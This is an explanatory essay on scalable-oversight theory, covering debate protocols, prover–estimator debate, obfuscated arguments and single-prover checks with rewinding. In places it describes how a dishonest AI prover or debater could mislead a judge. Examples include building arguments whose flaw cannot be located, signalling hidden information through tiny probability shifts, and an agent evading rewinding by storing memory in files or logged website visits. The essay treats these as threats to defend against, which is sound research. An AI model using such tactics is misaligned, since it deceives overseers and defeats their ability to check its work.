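1. The defender writes out the whole argument.
2. The challenger names one step that it says is wrong.
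3. The judge reads that step and the earlier parts it depends on, and decides whether the step is correct.

If the argument is correct, the defender wins wherever the challenger points. If the conclusion is false, some step is faulty, and an honest challenger can find it by working through the argument. Each honest debater's work grows as $T \log T$, only slightly faster than the argument's length $T$. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgements whether the argument has 100 steps or 100 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract. An expert can't read a whole contract every time a model in training writes one, but could rule on a single disputed passage.

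This works only for arguments that a person could check in full, given enough patience. The theorem doesn't apply if a model reaches the right answer through reasoning that no person could follow. The theorem also assumes that the oracle is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people consistently answer some questions wrongly.

### When people disagree

Suppose a model is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to exclude studies with a clear methodological flaw. Three-quarters of reviewers might see such a flaw in a particular study. The protocol then has to treat the human answer as a matter of chance, which the 2018 halving procedure could not do. A dishonest debater could have chosen outcomes that each looked plausible but together led to an extremely unlikely result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prevent this by having both debaters contribute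 to every random choice:

1. The defender states the probability $\hat p$ that a person would answer yes to the next question, such as 0.75.
2. Each debater contributes a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole number, so 0.40 and 0.85 give 0.25.
3. If the result is no greater than $\hat p$, they record the answer as yes. Otherwise they record no.
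4. The challenger can stop the debate if it thinks $\hat p$ is wrong. The judge then puts that one question to people many times, and the defender loses if the share who say yes is too far from $\hat p$.
5. If the challenger never stops the debate, the last recorded answer is the verdict.

Neither debater can control the random numbers, but the defender can still make errors too small for the judge to detect. Suppose a claim is true only if the answers to 1,000 questions are all yes, and people say yes to each with probability 0.999. The chance that all the answers are yes is about 37%. If the defender states a probability of 1 every time, each statement is wrong by only 0.001, but the debate always ends in a yes.

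The protocol therefore works only for procedures that satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how far small changes in the answers can affect the result. Let $M$ be the procedure, $\mathcal O$ people's actual answers and $\mathcal O'$ any other set of answers. The condition is

$$\big|\Pr[M^{\mathcal O}=1]-\Pr[M^{\mathcal O'}=1]\big| \;\le\; K \cdot \max_z \big|\Pr[\mathcal O(z)=1]-\Pr[\mathcal O'(z)=1]\big|$$

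If no answer's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the result's probability can change by at most $K$ points. A procedure that picks one of 1,000 questions at random and returns a person's answer has $K = 1$. A procedure that requires 1,000 yes answers can have a $K$ as high as 1,000.

The paper gives a formula for the number of human answers the judge needs if the challenger stops the debate. With $K=1$, it gives

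$$d = 150K = 150, \qquad r = 192\,d^2 \ln 100 = 192 \times 22{,}500 \times 4.605 \approx 19.9 \text{ million}$$

All 19.9 million answers are to the same disputed question, and collecting them at one a minute would take 38 years without a break. The number is this high partly because the proof uses a loose bound. The judge has to estimate a probability to within 1/1,200 with 98% confidence, which would take about 1.9 million answers by a standard sampling calculation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have also checked the theorem in Lean with different constants, which they recommend trusting over the printed ones.

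The number of answers doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it grows with $K^2$, so $K = 10$ would require two billion. The protocol saves human effort only if $K$ is well below $\sqrt{T}$, which is 1,000 for a million-step argument. The guarantee for a single debate is also weak. An honest defender of a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, and a false claim passes at most 40% of the time. Raising 60% to 95% would take a majority vote over about 65 debates. The theorem is therefore better evidence that human effort need not grow with the size of the task than that this version of the protocol is practical.

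The tolerance for small errors also lets a debater convey information about something the judge wasn't asked to decide. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can do this by shifting its stated probabilities by too little to affect its chances of winning. Each shift may reveal almost nothing, but the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The debate may therefore have influenced the judge in other ways even if the verdict is correct. Holland and colleagues suggest checking for small errors that persist over many rounds, which gives the judge more work.

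### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work in bits. The debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the input and the debate combined, to reach the right verdict when the honest side plays optimally.

Suppose a circuit of $s$ simple logic gates can compute the answer. The defender writes down the output of every gate, and the challenger gives the number of one gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads that number, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits, and then three more bits: the gate's output and its two inputs. The query complexity of the function $f$ that the circuit computes is therefore limited to

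$$\text{DQC}(f) \le \log_2 s + 3$$

With about a million gates ($2^{20}$), the judge reads at most 23 bits. If the answer can depend on any of the $n$ input bits, the judge must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits, or about 20 for a million-bit input. A judge who chooses at random which bits to read, and accepts an error rate of up to one third, still needs at least $\log_2 n - 3$ bits.

The main theorem shows that the problems a judge can decide through debate by reading a number of bits proportional to $\log n$ are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of helpful information that depends only on the length of the input. In the 2018 theorem, the judge might have had to read the whole debate. Here the defender also writes out how the judge would reach a verdict, and the judge checks one step of that calculation. The paper concludes that a million-bit input needs only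 around 20 queries, however hard the problem is. The theorem's guarantee is slightly weaker, because the number of queries grows with the size of the circuit that would judge the debate. For a circuit of a trillion gates, the limit is 43 bits.

These figures are small, but they don't translate directly into human time, because a person may have to read several pages to judge one disputed claim. The method also relies on the debaters knowing exactly how the judge calculates a verdict, which they can't know when the judge is a person. The paper lists opaque judges and debaters with limited computing power as open problems.

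### When the challenger has to guess

A challenger with limited computing power may detect that a claim is false without being able to locate the error. In the count of hospital notes, suppose the defender has miscounted one note and the challenger can't tell which half contains it. If the challenger picks a half at random in each of the 20 rounds, it has about one chance in a million of reaching that note.

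*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows that a challenger guessing at random is much more likely to find an error if the argument can survive a few mistakes. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and the defender says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the defender is wrong about at least 17 of its 66. A challenger that picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding a false statement. If the defender had said that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could change the verdict, and the chance might be as low as one in 50. The protocol lets the challenger win immediately by showing that an argument is too sensitive to errors, so the defender must find a sturdier one.

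Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number $\rho$, which is about 4 for the argument with 66 papers. If the defender is lying, a random choice weighted by the structure of the argument leads to another false statement with probability at least $1/\rho$. Over $d$ levels, the chance of exposing the lie is at least

$$\left(\frac{1}{\rho}\right)^{d}$$

If each statement rests on 99 more in the same way, a tree three levels deep has 970,299 leaves. With $\rho = 4$, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lying defender. About 190 debates, each ending in one human judgement, would catch such a defender 95% of the time. An honest defender with a suitable argument would win every debate.

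Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on such an argument if it can only ask for human judgements and knows nothing about how people make them. The number of judgements needed grows in proportion to $\rho^d$. When a claim is true only if both of its halves are true, $\rho$ is 2, so 20 levels give $2^{20}$, the same as checking every leaf. For a long proof or program in which every step has to be right, debate therefore saves the judge work only if the challenger can find the faulty step.

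## Arguments whose flaw no one can find

A dishonest debater can deliberately build an argument whose faulty step the challenger can't find. Barnes and Christiano (2020) report in *Debate update* that this happened in debates between people. They had fixed several other problems with debate by then, but not this one.

### How people defeated the honest side

In the physics debates, one person defended the correct answer and another defended a wrong one. Under one version of the rules, each made two to four claims in at most 250 characters and objected to the other's claims. The judge's verdict on the last round decided the debate. The researchers chose judges who read carefully but found the physics hard, selecting people who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong.

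Nobody can copy a human debater for cross-examination, so in one version a teammate stood in for the copy. The teammate saw the debate only up to the disputed statement, then answered questions about what the statement meant.

Barnes and colleagues describe an early debate, in which Barnes played both sides, about how far water squirts from two pipes. The honest side knew that without friction the two distances must be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that water from one pipe would go farther. The honest side was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. A judge might have found the perpetual-motion argument more convincing, but debate is meant to spare the judge weighing two whole arguments against each other.

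Barnes and Christiano came to believe that a dishonest debater could build a misleading argument like this for every physics problem they were studying. Their examples involve an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The early splits don't show which half of the argument contains the mistake, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it except by examining every claim. Cross-examination didn't help here, because a debater who doesn't know where the mistake is can answer every question consistently.

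These results come from a small set of problems, and the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes. Models might also be better than people at inventing such arguments.

### One false step in a thousand

An obfuscated argument, as Barnes and Christiano define it, meets four conditions:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
- A small number of faulty steps make the argument invalid.
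- The argument is so large that an unguided search is unlikely to reach a faulty step.
- Neither debater knows where the faults are, so the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

In the simplest case, an argument has $N$ plausible steps and exactly one is false. An honest opponent who can only guess finds the false step with probability $1/N$. With 1,000 steps, the liar wins 999 out of 1,000 debates on average. As with the miscounted hospital note, repeatedly splitting the argument in half doesn't help an opponent who has to guess which half contains the false step each time.

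Developers would need about 3,000 debates for a 95% chance of exposing the false step, although a judge who read all 1,000 steps would find it. They could instead make the penalty for being caught 1,000 times as large as the reward for winning. But if the judge wrongly rejects one correct step in 1,000, honest debaters would receive that penalty just as often.

### Building a flaw without knowing where it is

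A debater can make such an argument without knowing which step is false. In a recipe Barnes and Christiano give in formal logic, the debater defends a claim $X$ by picking another statement $B$ that is about 50% likely to be true and replacing $X$ with two claims, $B \Rightarrow X$ and $(B \Rightarrow X) \Rightarrow X$. Anyone who accepts both has to accept $X$.

| | $B \Rightarrow X$ | $(B \Rightarrow X) \Rightarrow X$ |
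|---|---|---|
| $X$ is true | True | True |
| $X$ is false and $B$ is true | False | True |
| $X$ is false and $B$ is false | True | False |

If $X$ is false, exactly one of the two claims is false, and someone who doesn't know whether $B$ is true can't tell which. The debater can then split each claim in the same way, using a new statement each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of which is false.

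In an ordinary debate, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely if their answer is wrong. The subclaim also has to sound like something an honest debater would say. After enough of these choices, the dishonest debater either ends up defending a true claim or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

### Why rejecting these arguments also rejects true ones

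Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, to illustrate the judge's difficulty. An honest debater can show that the number isn't prime without finding either factor. For any odd prime $n$, dividing $2^{n-1}$ by $n$ leaves a remainder of 1. For example, dividing $2^{14}$ by 15 leaves 4, so 15 can't be prime, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 3 and 5. Practical tests refine this idea, and the honest debater can back up the result with a proof that the test works.

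The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor no larger than its square root, so the debater picks a number $X$ below the square root and claims that there is no factor below $X$ and none between $X$ and the square root. One of these claims is false, but with a well-chosen $X$ the honest debater can't tell which. If the honest debater could always pick the false one, about 1,000 rounds would find a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer.

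The dishonest debater can also claim that the proof of the test contains a mistake that nobody can locate. The judge then has two long arguments and a vague objection to each. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one, so the judge can rarely tell them apart by checking a small random sample.

The procedure is unsound if the judge accepts long arguments whenever the opponent can't name a fault. It is incomplete if the judge rejects them whenever the opponent says there is a fault somewhere, because an opponent can say this about any long argument.

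Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example itself would defeat debate. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. In physics, an expert may distrust an argument because similar approaches have turned out messy in the past, and distrust based on that kind of experience is harder to justify to a judge.

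The honest physics arguments were long too. In two partial examples, the honest side had written about 30 claims after expanding less than half of the argument. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

Amplification has a similar weakness. An overseer may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer reliably, and may be unable to tell this decomposition from a good one without examining the whole tree of subquestions.

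### Prover–estimator debate

Doubly efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by making the defender write out every step in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers what happens when that would take too long. A model might solve a problem quickly with shortcuts learned in training, although the version a person could check is far longer. Expanding only the disputed parts would save a lot of work, but the faulty part may then be impossible to locate. The essay suggests a method that works in some cases but not others, in which the challenger gives its opponent related problems whose answers the challenger has planted. In the factoring example, the challenger could multiply two primes it has chosen and see whether the opponent can find them.

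Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the honest opponent's job instead. A prover makes the argument, and an estimator says how likely each part is to be true without having to find the flaw. The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover says whether the original claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too low, about right or too high, and splits the claim into $q$ subclaims.
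3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The system draws one combination at random using those probabilities and works out whether it would make the claim true. It then pays the prover according to how far this result differs from the estimator's earlier probability, and in which direction.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that subclaim as the new claim.
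6. At the last level, the judge rules on the chosen subclaim, and the ruling replaces the random draw.

If $\hat p$ is the estimator's earlier probability, the prover's payment with $k$ levels still to go is

$$r^k\, a\,(m - \hat p)$$

Here $m$ is 1 if the draw or the ruling makes the claim true and 0 if not, and $a$ is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". Because $r$ is less than 1, the stakes rise as the debate nears the judge. The prover also gets a small initial reward if a random draw from the estimator's first probability matches the prover's answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

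Suppose the prover offers the argument with 1,000 steps, one of them false. The estimator knows that the conclusion is false, so it says that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the one. These probabilities are consistent with its original verdict, so the prover gains nothing from the comparison. The prover then picks a step and says that 99.9% is too low. The judge will find the step true 99.9% of the time, and the prover's average payment is

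$$0.999 \times (1 - 0.999) + 0.001 \times (0 - 0.999) = 0$$

Saying "too high" also scores zero on average. To score higher, the prover would need some information about where the flaw is, and in an obfuscated argument it has none.

### What the protocol guarantees

The completeness guarantee covers provers that can answer every subclaim correctly and whose arguments are stable, a condition explained below. With $d$ levels of splitting and a stability limit $\rho$, the developer sets $r = 1/\rho$. An honest prover then earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever the estimator does. An estimator that lies about the original claim must either keep lying until the judge's ruling contradicts it or switch to the truth and contradict itself. Because the stakes rise, the prover gains more at that point than it lost earlier.

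For soundness, the theorem says that for every prover there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payment to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

A prover that always lies therefore earns at most $\eta$, even if its arguments are unstable and nobody can find their flaws. The estimator can reduce $\eta$ by using more compute. Training should produce a truthful prover if the estimator keeps adapting to the prover's current strategy, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

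The estimator doesn't need an exponential advantage over the prover, but it could still need a lot of compute. The bound on its size is proportional to $2^{3q}/\eta^2$. The factor $2^{3q}$ is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, an honest prover may earn as little as 1/256, and limiting $\eta$ to a tenth of that makes $1/\eta^2$ about 6.6 million. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it constructs one using the correct answers to all the subclaims. Developers would not have those answers, so they would have to find a good estimator through training.

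The guarantee also depends on the two models having similar knowledge. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a reader asked what happens if the prover can identify the flaw but the estimator can't. Irving replied that similar models with access to each other's reasoning shouldn't be able to hide flaws from each other, but that a stronger or very different prover could.

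Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked about consistent human bias, such as always rating negative-sounding claims as improbable. An estimator that predicts the biased rulings may contradict its own earlier probabilities, while one that gives accurate probabilities will lose when the judge rules. Irving called this a big issue that needs more work.

### A true claim that passes and one that fails

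An argument is stable if small errors about its parts can't greatly change its conclusion. Suppose the estimator's probabilities make each subclaim wrong at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. A split is $\rho$-stable if, for every such set of probabilities,

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion is wrong}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

This resembles the Lipschitz condition in doubly efficient debate, but it applies to every split the prover might use. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects it.

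Suppose the hospital sets $\rho = 1.5$ and allows one split before the judge rules. An honest prover with a stable argument then earns at least $1/1.5^2 \approx 0.44$. The prover makes two true claims. The first is that the new appointment system can handle Monday morning's bookings. Three independent load tests support this claim, which holds if any two passed. The second is that moving to the new system preserves patients' records, which requires the export, conversion and import all to work.

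A dishonest estimator assigns both claims a probability of zero. To be consistent, it must account for two failed load tests but only one faulty step in the transfer of records. It divides this doubt evenly among the tests and among the steps, so that no single probability is very wrong.

| | Any two of three load tests | All three transfer steps |
|---|---|---|
| Subclaims the estimator must call false | 2 | 1 |
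| Probability it gives each true subclaim | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Prover's payment when the judge confirms one | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Guaranteed payment for a stable argument | 0.44 | 0.44 |

An honest estimator would give the prover a reward of 0.44 in each case. Lying about the load tests therefore leaves the estimator worse off than honesty would, but lying about the transfer leaves it better off. The prover's reward for the transfer argument falls below the guaranteed level, so the hospital can't treat the claim as established, even though every step is correct.

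The hospital could set $\rho$ to 3, which would lower the guaranteed payment to 0.11 and let the transfer argument qualify. Longer chains require many more debates. If 1,024 steps must all be right and the prover halves the argument ten times, $\rho$ has to be 2 and the guaranteed payment is only 1/2,048. The number of debates needed is then about the same as the number of steps, as in Li and colleagues' protocol.

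### How often real arguments are stable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect small values of $\rho$ in empirical science and law, where conclusions often rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Mathematical proofs, by contrast, usually need every step. The researchers suggest that developers may be able to require machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover–estimator debate for the rest.

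Software doesn't fit neatly into either group. The claim that the hospital's new system behaves like the old one is false if any part of it is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that the prover supply enough reliable tests that the code probably works, even if the estimator is uncertain about each one. But the tests could all miss the same error, for instance if they all assume universal time.

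Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof in 2025 that stable arguments exist whenever the claims a judge can check have enough independent evidence behind them. The 2026 revision does not include that result. Even if the result holds, someone has to establish that the evidence is independent. They ask whether a judge could do this reliably for as few as three pieces of evidence, and they leave open how often independent evidence is available in practice.

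Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In comments on the 2025 version, Barnes said the protocol doesn't solve the original physics examples and excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate. Under the corrected definition, such arguments can qualify with a larger $\rho$, but the saving may disappear. Barnes also saw reasons for hope, since the recipe for building obfuscated arguments may not work for every claim, and the honest debaters in 2020 might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

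Irving thinks the experiments since the original work have been too underpowered to detect the problem. Barnes would prefer to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and to test whether they reach the right answer very reliably rather than whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Jacob Pfau proposed using questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" to test how often stable arguments exist. The debaters would see the textbook's proof, but the judge would not. A dishonest debater could present a different valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like for such a question.

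## Checking a single system without an honest opponent

Every form of debate needs a second model that can oppose the first and has a reason to do so. *How to Avoid Debate*, by Chen, Kalai and Xi, points out that developers may not be able to count on having such a model. The two models must have equal abilities, and one of them must argue for the truth. If developers trained both the same way, whatever made one dishonest might affect the other too. Chen and colleagues therefore ask how much a judge can establish by questioning a single system that may be lying.

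### Random questions instead of a challenger

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker judge that a claim is true. The judge's questions depend on random numbers, so the prover can't prepare for them. A prover with a true claim can always pass, while one with a false claim fails with high probability whatever it does.

The hospital's count of allergy notes is a convenient example. The defender counted 30,700 in the first half of the notes and 30,504 in the second, and the challenger knew that the second count was wrong. A judge without a challenger doesn't know which half to choose, but can test both together by drawing a random number $r$ and asking the prover to defend a mixture of the two counts:

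$$(1-r)\times 30{,}700 + r\times 30{,}504$$

If $r$ is 7, the mixture is 29,328, but the correct counts of 30,700 and 31,250 would give 34,550. The prover therefore has another false claim to defend, as it would with any $r$ except 0. The mixture is a total over 524,288 pairs of notes, in which a note counts as 1 if it records an allergy and 0 if it doesn't, so the prover can split it in half again and the judge draws a new random number. After 20 rounds, the claim concerns a single number that mixes all 1,048,576 notes.

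The judge does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime $p$, so there are $p$ possible values of $r$. In each round, at most one of these values turns a false claim into a true one. With a prime near a billion, a lying prover's chance of getting through all 20 rounds is at most about one in 50 million.

The judge still has to check the last number. This is easy if a short formula generates the list, because the judge can turn the formula into a polynomial and evaluate it at the random numbers. By 1992, theorists had used a more elaborate version of this method to prove that one untrusted prover can convince a judge of any true claim in PSPACE, the class that debate covers.

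### Why the method fails for human judgement

No formula generates the hospital's list. A person can say whether note 734,211 records an allergy but can't judge a random mixture of a million notes, so the judge could calculate the final number only by having someone read every note.

A theorem relativises if it stays true when the prover and the judge can both consult any oracle. Debate's PSPACE theorem relativises because the challenger steers the dispute to one question that the oracle can answer, but the theorem for a single prover does not relativise. *How to Avoid Debate* reports that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute consider an interactive proof result relevant to AI safety only if it relativises.

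In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) prove that no protocol can solve this problem for every computation. They study a random oracle, whose answer to one question reveals nothing about its answers to others. For any $t$, some $t$-step computations can't be checked unless the number of questions the judge asks the oracle grows in proportion to $t$. This holds even if the judge and prover can exchange many messages, and even if the protocol only has to resist provers with limited access to the oracle.

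A prover can cheat by changing one answer and carrying out the rest of the computation honestly. Everything it reports is then consistent, and the judge can discover the change only by asking that exact question. If the result depends on one answer out of 1,000, a judge who checks 60 at random will find it 6% of the time.

Human answers are not random, so a protocol could try to exploit their patterns, but it would have to assume something about what those patterns are. Chen and colleagues show that under one strong assumption, that the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, the judge needs only one question. However, that question is about a random point like the mixture above, so a trusted database server could calculate the answer but a person couldn't.

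### Spot-checking a robust computation

Chen and colleagues' other solution is to restrict which computations the judge accepts. A computation is $\varepsilon$-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose the computation asks $Q$ questions on input $x$, and the prover's record $w$ gives $w_j$ as the answer to question $j$. Let $q_j(w)$ be the question the computation would ask at that point, given the earlier answers in the record. Then robustness requires

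$$\#\{j : w_j \neq \mathcal O(q_j(w))\} \le \varepsilon Q \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; C(x,w) = C^{\mathcal O}(x)$$

where $C(x,w)$ is the output with the recorded answers and $C^{\mathcal O}(x)$ is the output with the true ones. The condition is demanding when later questions depend on earlier answers. One wrong answer near the start may send the computation down a completely different path, but it counts as a single error if every later answer is correct for the question asked.

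The cheapest version of the protocol has four steps:

1. The prover runs the whole computation, records every question and answer, and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record. It can't change the record afterwards without breaking the cryptography.
2. The prover gives a short proof that it knows a record with this fingerprint, and that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output. This step doesn't involve the oracle, so established methods work.
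3. The judge picks entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the judge puts the same questions to the oracle.
4. The judge accepts if every answer matches.

If the claimed output is wrong, more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the recorded answers must be wrong. The chance that $k$ random checks miss all of them is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

With a 5% threshold and 60 checks, the probability of missing a false claim is $0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$, so the judge exposes one about 95% of the time. Sixty checks are enough whether there are a thousand questions or a billion. For the same confidence, the judge would need 299 checks with a 1% threshold and nearly 3,000 with a 0.1% threshold.

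This version is secure only against provers that can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version that resists provers with unlimited computing power, but it requires much more work from the judge. For a million questions and a 5% threshold, part of the judge's running time grows in proportion to 50,000 times the length of the longest chain of steps in the computation.

### Rewinding the prover

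*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cryptography with an advantage developers have over an AI model. Developers can save the model's state, ask it a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The restored model has no memory of what happened after the save.

Suppose the judge wants to see entries 17 and 403 of the prover's record. A prover that hasn't fixed its record could answer both truthfully and put its false answers elsewhere. The judge therefore saves the prover's state when the record should be complete, and returns to that state before each question. When the judge asks about entry 403, the prover's state contains no trace of the question about entry 17. Each answer can depend only on the entry number, which is equivalent to the prover having written down the whole record in advance. Cross-examination in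 debate relies on the same idea.

The judge must also confirm that the record leads to the claimed output, without reading the whole record. The prover therefore records every intermediate step and encodes the record with an error-correcting code, so that the encodings of any two different records differ in many places. The judge can then read a few places in the encoding and tell with high probability whether the record contains an invalid step.

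For a computation with $n$ bits of input, $m$ bits of output and $S$ steps, the resources required in the main theorem grow as follows, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Cost | Grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Judge's running time | $n + m + 1/\varepsilon$ |
| Answers the judge needs from the oracle | $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Honest prover's running time | $n + m + S + 1/\varepsilon$ |
| Data exchanged | $1/\varepsilon$ |

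The judge first has to process a description of the computation, which takes time roughly proportional to $n+m+S$, but it can reuse the result for every later input. An honest prover always passes. A prover with a wrong output passes at most a third of the time, even with unlimited computing power, and 26 repetitions reduce that to less than one in a trillion. The computation needs to be robust only on the input being checked, while *How to Avoid Debate* requires robustness on every input.

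Avoiding cryptography may matter more as AI systems improve. Guan and colleagues cite AI-discovered results, still under review, that would undermine some widely used assumptions about which problems are hard. Rewinding also made the prover faster in one test. On an ordinary hash function with no oracle, it ran about twice as fast as the prover in a leading cryptographic system, partly because security settings can be lower when the prover gets only one attempt.

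The guarantee fails if a dishonest prover has storage that the judge doesn't rewind. For example, an agent could record in a file that the judge had asked about entry 17, then read the file after the restore. The judge would have to restore the agent's whole machine, and even then the agent could use a website that logs visits as memory. The theorem also leaves out the time it takes to copy a large model's state when saving and restoring it.

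In theory, rewinding one prover is as powerful as questioning several provers who can't communicate. A related open problem, listed by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is whether methods from proofs with several provers could bring counterarguments and cross-examination back into prover–estimator debate.

### An experiment with 67 million questions

Guan and colleagues measured the overhead of rewinding on MNIST, the digit images from the first debate experiment. The oracle was a small classifier like the judge in that experiment. It predicted whether a view of six random ink pixels came from a particular digit, such as a 5. The computation ran the oracle on many views of one image and returned whether most of them supported the proposed digit.

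The number of views ranged from 256 to $2^{26}$, about 67 million. At every size, the judge needed a median of 74 to 80 answers from the classifier, because the median threshold stayed near 31%. At the largest size, the judge needed 840,000 times fewer answers than running the computation directly, and about an eighth of the time. The prover took about 60 times as long as a direct run. With a 5% threshold, the same level of security would require about 550 answers.

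All the provers in the experiment were honest, so it measured the resources the protocol uses. Only the theorem supports the claim that the protocol catches lies. The researchers also chose images whose results were robust. A judge who only wants to know how a majority votes doesn't need a prover, since a similar number of random questions would give a good estimate. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose its next questions, and the computation in this experiment did neither.

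### Proofs for work in progress

An AI agent may work for weeks and receive new instructions along the way. In *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) let the prover update a short proof after each step without keeping a history of earlier steps. Anyone relying on the agent's current state can then check it before the work is finished.

This requires more robustness. In the earlier example, 66 of 99 papers support a claim. The verdict that most papers support it would still hold after 16 wrong answers, but a single wrong answer could change the count from 66 to 65. The robustness condition has to hold for whatever state the proof certifies, so the method can protect the verdict but not the count.

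The judge also needs a secret key to hide which answers it will check. A prover that could work this out could put its false answers elsewhere. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that, for robust computations in general, a fixed public check can't have both few questions to the oracle and a short set of public parameters.

Their alternative is for the oracle to sign each answer digitally. The prover can't forge a signature, so the computation needn't be robust, and anyone can check the proof without consulting the oracle. But the prover needs a signed answer to every question in the computation. A database can supply a million signed answers, but a human expert would have to make a million judgements, which is the work oversight is supposed to avoid. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) uses signed answers for proofs that don't reveal the underlying information, which could suit confidential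 records such as the hospital's notes.

### Lipschitz, stable and robust

Doubly efficient debate, prover–estimator debate and spot-checking all limit how much a result can depend on single answers, but in different ways.

| | Lipschitz | Stable | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors allowed | A small change in the probability of every answer | A small chance that each subclaim is wrong | A small share of answers completely wrong |
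| Effect on the result | Its probability changes at most $K$ times as much | It is wrong at most $\rho$ times as often | None |
| Where the condition applies | The whole procedure | Every split the prover uses | The whole computation |
| How the judge catches a lie | A challenger stops the debate at a wrong probability | An estimator's probabilities deny the liar a profit | Random checks find a wrong answer |

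A procedure can satisfy the Lipschitz condition without being robust. Suppose it asks 1,000 questions but returns only the answer to the last one. Then $K$ is 1, because the probability of the result changes exactly as much as the probability of that answer. But an error in the last answer alone reverses the result, so the procedure isn't robust even at a threshold of 0.1%. A challenger would point to that error, whereas 60 random checks would miss it 94% of the time.

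When people always agree on the answers, robustness does imply a Lipschitz limit. If each answer changes with probability at most $\delta$, then on average at most a fraction $\delta$ of them change. The chance that more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ change is therefore at most $\delta/\varepsilon$, which means that

$$K \le \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

or 20 for a 5% threshold.

Robustness has no direct equivalent for questions on which people disagree, because the definition assumes the oracle always gives the same answer. In the earlier caffeine example, three-quarters of reviewers saw a flaw in a study. If an honest prover records "yes" for that study, a randomly chosen reviewer will contradict it a quarter of the time. The judge could treat the majority view of a large panel as the oracle's answer, but every check would then take many people's time.

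Stability at every split doesn't guarantee much robustness in a deep argument. Consider an argument in which each claim rests on three others and holds if any two of them do. If all the claims are true, each split has $\rho = 1.5$. Ten levels give 59,049 leaves, and a liar can reverse the conclusion by changing $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ of them, or 1.7%:

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1.5^{10}} \approx 0.017$$

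About 172 random checks, still far fewer than 59,049, would catch this lie 95% of the time. But when every leaf has to be right, random checks save almost nothing, just as in the debate protocols.

### Can real work meet the conditions?

Single-prover proofs apply only to tasks that someone has written as a procedure that consults people. They share the assumption, which Irving describes in the theory of debate, that running the full procedure with human answers would give a safe result but be impractical. *How to Avoid Debate* lists tasks that nobody knows how to describe as a procedure as an open problem.

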